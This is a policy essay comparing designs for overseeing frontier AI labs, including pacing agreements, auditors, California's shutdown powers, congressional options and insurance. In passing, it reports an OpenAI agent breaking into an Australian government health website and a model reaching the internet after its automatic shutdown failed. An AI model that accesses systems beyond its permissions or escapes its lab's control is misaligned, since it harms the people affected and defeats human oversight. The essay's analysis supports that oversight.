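Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concerns the speed of development more than the design of a regulator. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fladgate, describes his three-part plan, in which outside evaluators would have permanent access to labs, the labs would agree on common safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed his call, and nearly 1,400 lab employees had already signed a petition for pacing that summer.

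Anthropic could start the first part without the other companies, and did so with METR. The second part could break competition law, because if three companies that sell similar products agree to delay better ones, they avoid competing with each other, even though the delay may protect the public. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that labs could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned of "moat digging", meaning that the labs might use the rules to keep out competitors.

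Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Gomez has an interest in the matter too, since Cohere competes with these labs and had the lowest-scoring safety policy of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. His objection is still sound for SAFA, because its founders would set the threshold, the tests and the auditors' qualifications. It applies less to a rule that a government writes in public and that covers only the most capable models.

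Elon Musk suggested that competing labs test one another's models. Rivals have the necessary experts and a reason to look hard for faults. But they would also see each other's secrets, and two labs that tested each other repeatedly might become lenient. A regulator could reduce the risk of leniency by repeating some of the tests.

### Losing ground to other countries

President Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers "hoaxes". Many people who oppose a slowdown fear that it would let China overtake the United States. That fear grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

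How much of its lead a country would lose depends on what the rule delays. A review before release costs a lab a month of sales, but its researchers can use the model in the meantime, so the country's lead in research hardly changes. A limit on research reduces that lead directly. The objection is therefore weak against Hassabis's review and much stronger against the measures that would help most if research sped up within months.

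Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government can already steal models from American companies. If he is right, a faster American lab would also supply China with better models, making the American lead less valuable. A rule that made labs secure their models before training stronger ones would then protect that lead.

An international agreement would address the objection more fully. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Sam Altman promised a slowdown at OpenAI and asked governments to set standards for frontier AI, at home and jointly, as Stan reported. In 2023, he and two colleagues had suggested an international authority for the most powerful AI, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They need a country's agreement to inspect it, and they report breaches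 to governments, which decide what to do.

Inspectors could count advanced chips and measure how much power a data centre uses, though they can't measure the danger of a training run the way they can weigh uranium. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that governments can limit frontier development in ways that auditors can verify. Verification would still depend on countries letting inspectors in. North Korea, for example, expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

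Negotiation would also take time. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. If AI progress continued at its recent rate, the length of task that models can complete would double more than ten times in the same amount of time. Neither the United States nor China, which would have to agree first, joined November's Paris declaration.

Other countries cannot protect themselves by regulating only their own labs. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website in June, and on 10 November Australia announced plans for a dedicated frontier AI regulator. Companies would have to keep security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not published a draft law, a start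 date or the size of the penalties. The rules would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, so the government's strongest threat would probably be to exclude an American lab from a fairly small market.

### California's recommendations

The most detailed official proposal comes from California, where several of the largest labs are based. In November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that state officials had prepared with four outside experts. Under them, the state would set minimum standards for labs, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

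Licensed private organisations would turn the standards into tests, assess the labs continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked expertise. The report also asks the state to consider assigning auditors to labs, so that companies could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. State assignment would remove much of that pressure, and the right to unredacted findings would solve a problem METR faced at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

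The state could also order a lab to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of people losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, although the lab could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. These limits make it easier to answer the charge that officials would use the power to punish companies they disliked.

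An oversight body can't order a shutdown until it learns of the danger. Labs would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, but the model that reached the internet on 20 September did so for less than three hours before OpenAI stopped the run. According to Fladgate, OpenAI's automatic shutdown had failed, so engineers stopped the run by hand. Another of California's recommendations, requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, would help more with an incident like that. An inspector who asked for a demonstration in August might have found the fault. A shutdown order would be more useful against a danger that lasted for days, or a lab that refused to stop.

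California also wants the power to limit recursive self-improvement, which it describes as an AI model designing its successor without human input. If officials applied that definition strictly, the limit might not restrict anyone yet, since people still supervise even the research that Claude leads at Anthropic. METR has warned that research could speed up greatly before AI takes over all of it, so a rule that applied only to fully automated research could take effect too late.

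Another recommendation would require labs to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could base a limit on that figure, but it would have to be severe. In Gan's model, halving the pace of research means cutting its share of the lab's computing power to a quarter of what it was. The lab's total doubles every six months, so after a year the smaller share would amount to as many machines as before the cut, and better models would have made each machine more productive. Regulators would need to tighten the limit regularly or cap the number of machines instead of the share.

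None of these proposals is law yet. California's legislature can start considering bills on 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. A lab could move its riskiest work to another state, though it would still have employees and customers in California. Congress could also override state rules, and California has little power over a Chinese lab that publishes its models online.

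### Congress and the president's veto

Congress could regulate labs in every state. According to Tam, several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports and pre-deployment evaluations, and would create ways to suspend dangerous systems. None has become law, and any that this Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one meets in January.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, a delaying tactic in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to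 join the Democrats.

Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, doubts that those majorities exist for rules strict enough to slow the labs. But he expects wide support for narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft, and perhaps for incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and shutdown powers. Congress could also fund CAISSI through an annual spending or defence bill, which a president finds hard to veto. CAISSI could then hire more testers, but it would still need a lab's permission to test anything.

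Congressional committees could hold hearings without the president's approval and make lab employees testify under oath about which models they are training and which safety results they have not published. This would give a new Congress limited power to inspect labs within weeks of taking office, but not to stop a training run. Some future committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

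Trump's opposition may also be less firm than it sounds in his speeches. His administration has blocked models, demanded incident reports and considered a regulator under the SEC. He could use the Super Intelligence Force's report, due by 1 February, to support a permanent body, perhaps presenting it as a way to protect America's lead. He has given no sign, however, that he would let such a body slow the labs down.

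### Insurance in place of a regulator

Trout proposes compulsory insurance, which would give the job of judging labs to companies that lose money if they judge badly. An insurer could inspect a lab, charge more if its controls were poor, and refuse to cover it if they were very bad. If the law forbade training a frontier model without insurance, a refusal would stop the lab from training one, and no official would have to order it.

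Ordinary insurance premiums might not influence a rich lab much. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion of damage and the insurer thinks a claim for the full amount has a 1 in 500 chance each year. The insurer must charge at least $20 million a year. If better monitoring halves the risk, the lab saves $10 million a year, which would have paid for about five hours of Anthropic's computing power in early 2026. The lab would take more notice if the insurer made good monitoring a condition of the policy.

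Insurers also have no long record of AI accidents to calculate the risk from. They can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than they own, so they have little reason to care whether the damage would be ten times their capital or a thousand times. This is a serious weakness, because Trout wants the insurance to prevent catastrophes. Insurance could therefore help a regulator with more ordinary dangers, such as break-ins during tests, but it would be a poor replacement for a regulator.

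### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each body would have the powers its supporters describe.

| Design | Harm during training or internal testing | A lab outside the rules or the country | Research that speeds up within months | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Poor, because its review comes just before release | Voluntary at first, later any frontier model deployed in the US | Quarterly tests could fall behind, and its power to slow labs is vague | Proposal |
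| Regulator under the SEC | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stalled |
| SAFA | Could set rules for reporting, but has no known way to enforce them | Probably only companies that join | Quick to start, but a lab could leave | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Thomas's supervised industry body | Good, since it would audit training and test internal models | Good for US developers, partial for foreign and open models | Industry could draft rules quickly, but the supervisor must approve them | Needs a law |
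| Federal agency that can block releases | Depends on whether the law covers internal use | Good in the US, partial for open models | Could be slow to create and to change its rules | Needs a law |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Good if evaluators can see training | Poor until governments agree | Good while every leading lab cooperates | Evaluators have begun work, but the labs have no agreement to slow down |
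| International agency | Depends on its right to inspect | Good only for countries that join | Would probably arrive too late | Proposal |
| California's recommendations | Good, with continuous testing and emergency shutdown | Poor outside the state's reach | Good if the state keeps tightening its limits | Needs a state law |
| Compulsory insurance | Fair, if insurers can inspect training | Only labs that the law covers | Poor, because insurers have no past data | Needs a law |

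California's plan and Thomas's industry body address internal harm best because they cover a lab's work long before release. Neither can control a foreign lab that keeps its models at home and sells nothing in the United States. An international agency might, but only if that lab's government agreed. American rules could still come before an international agreement, since the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened at American labs and a country that already inspects its own labs has more to offer in a negotiation.
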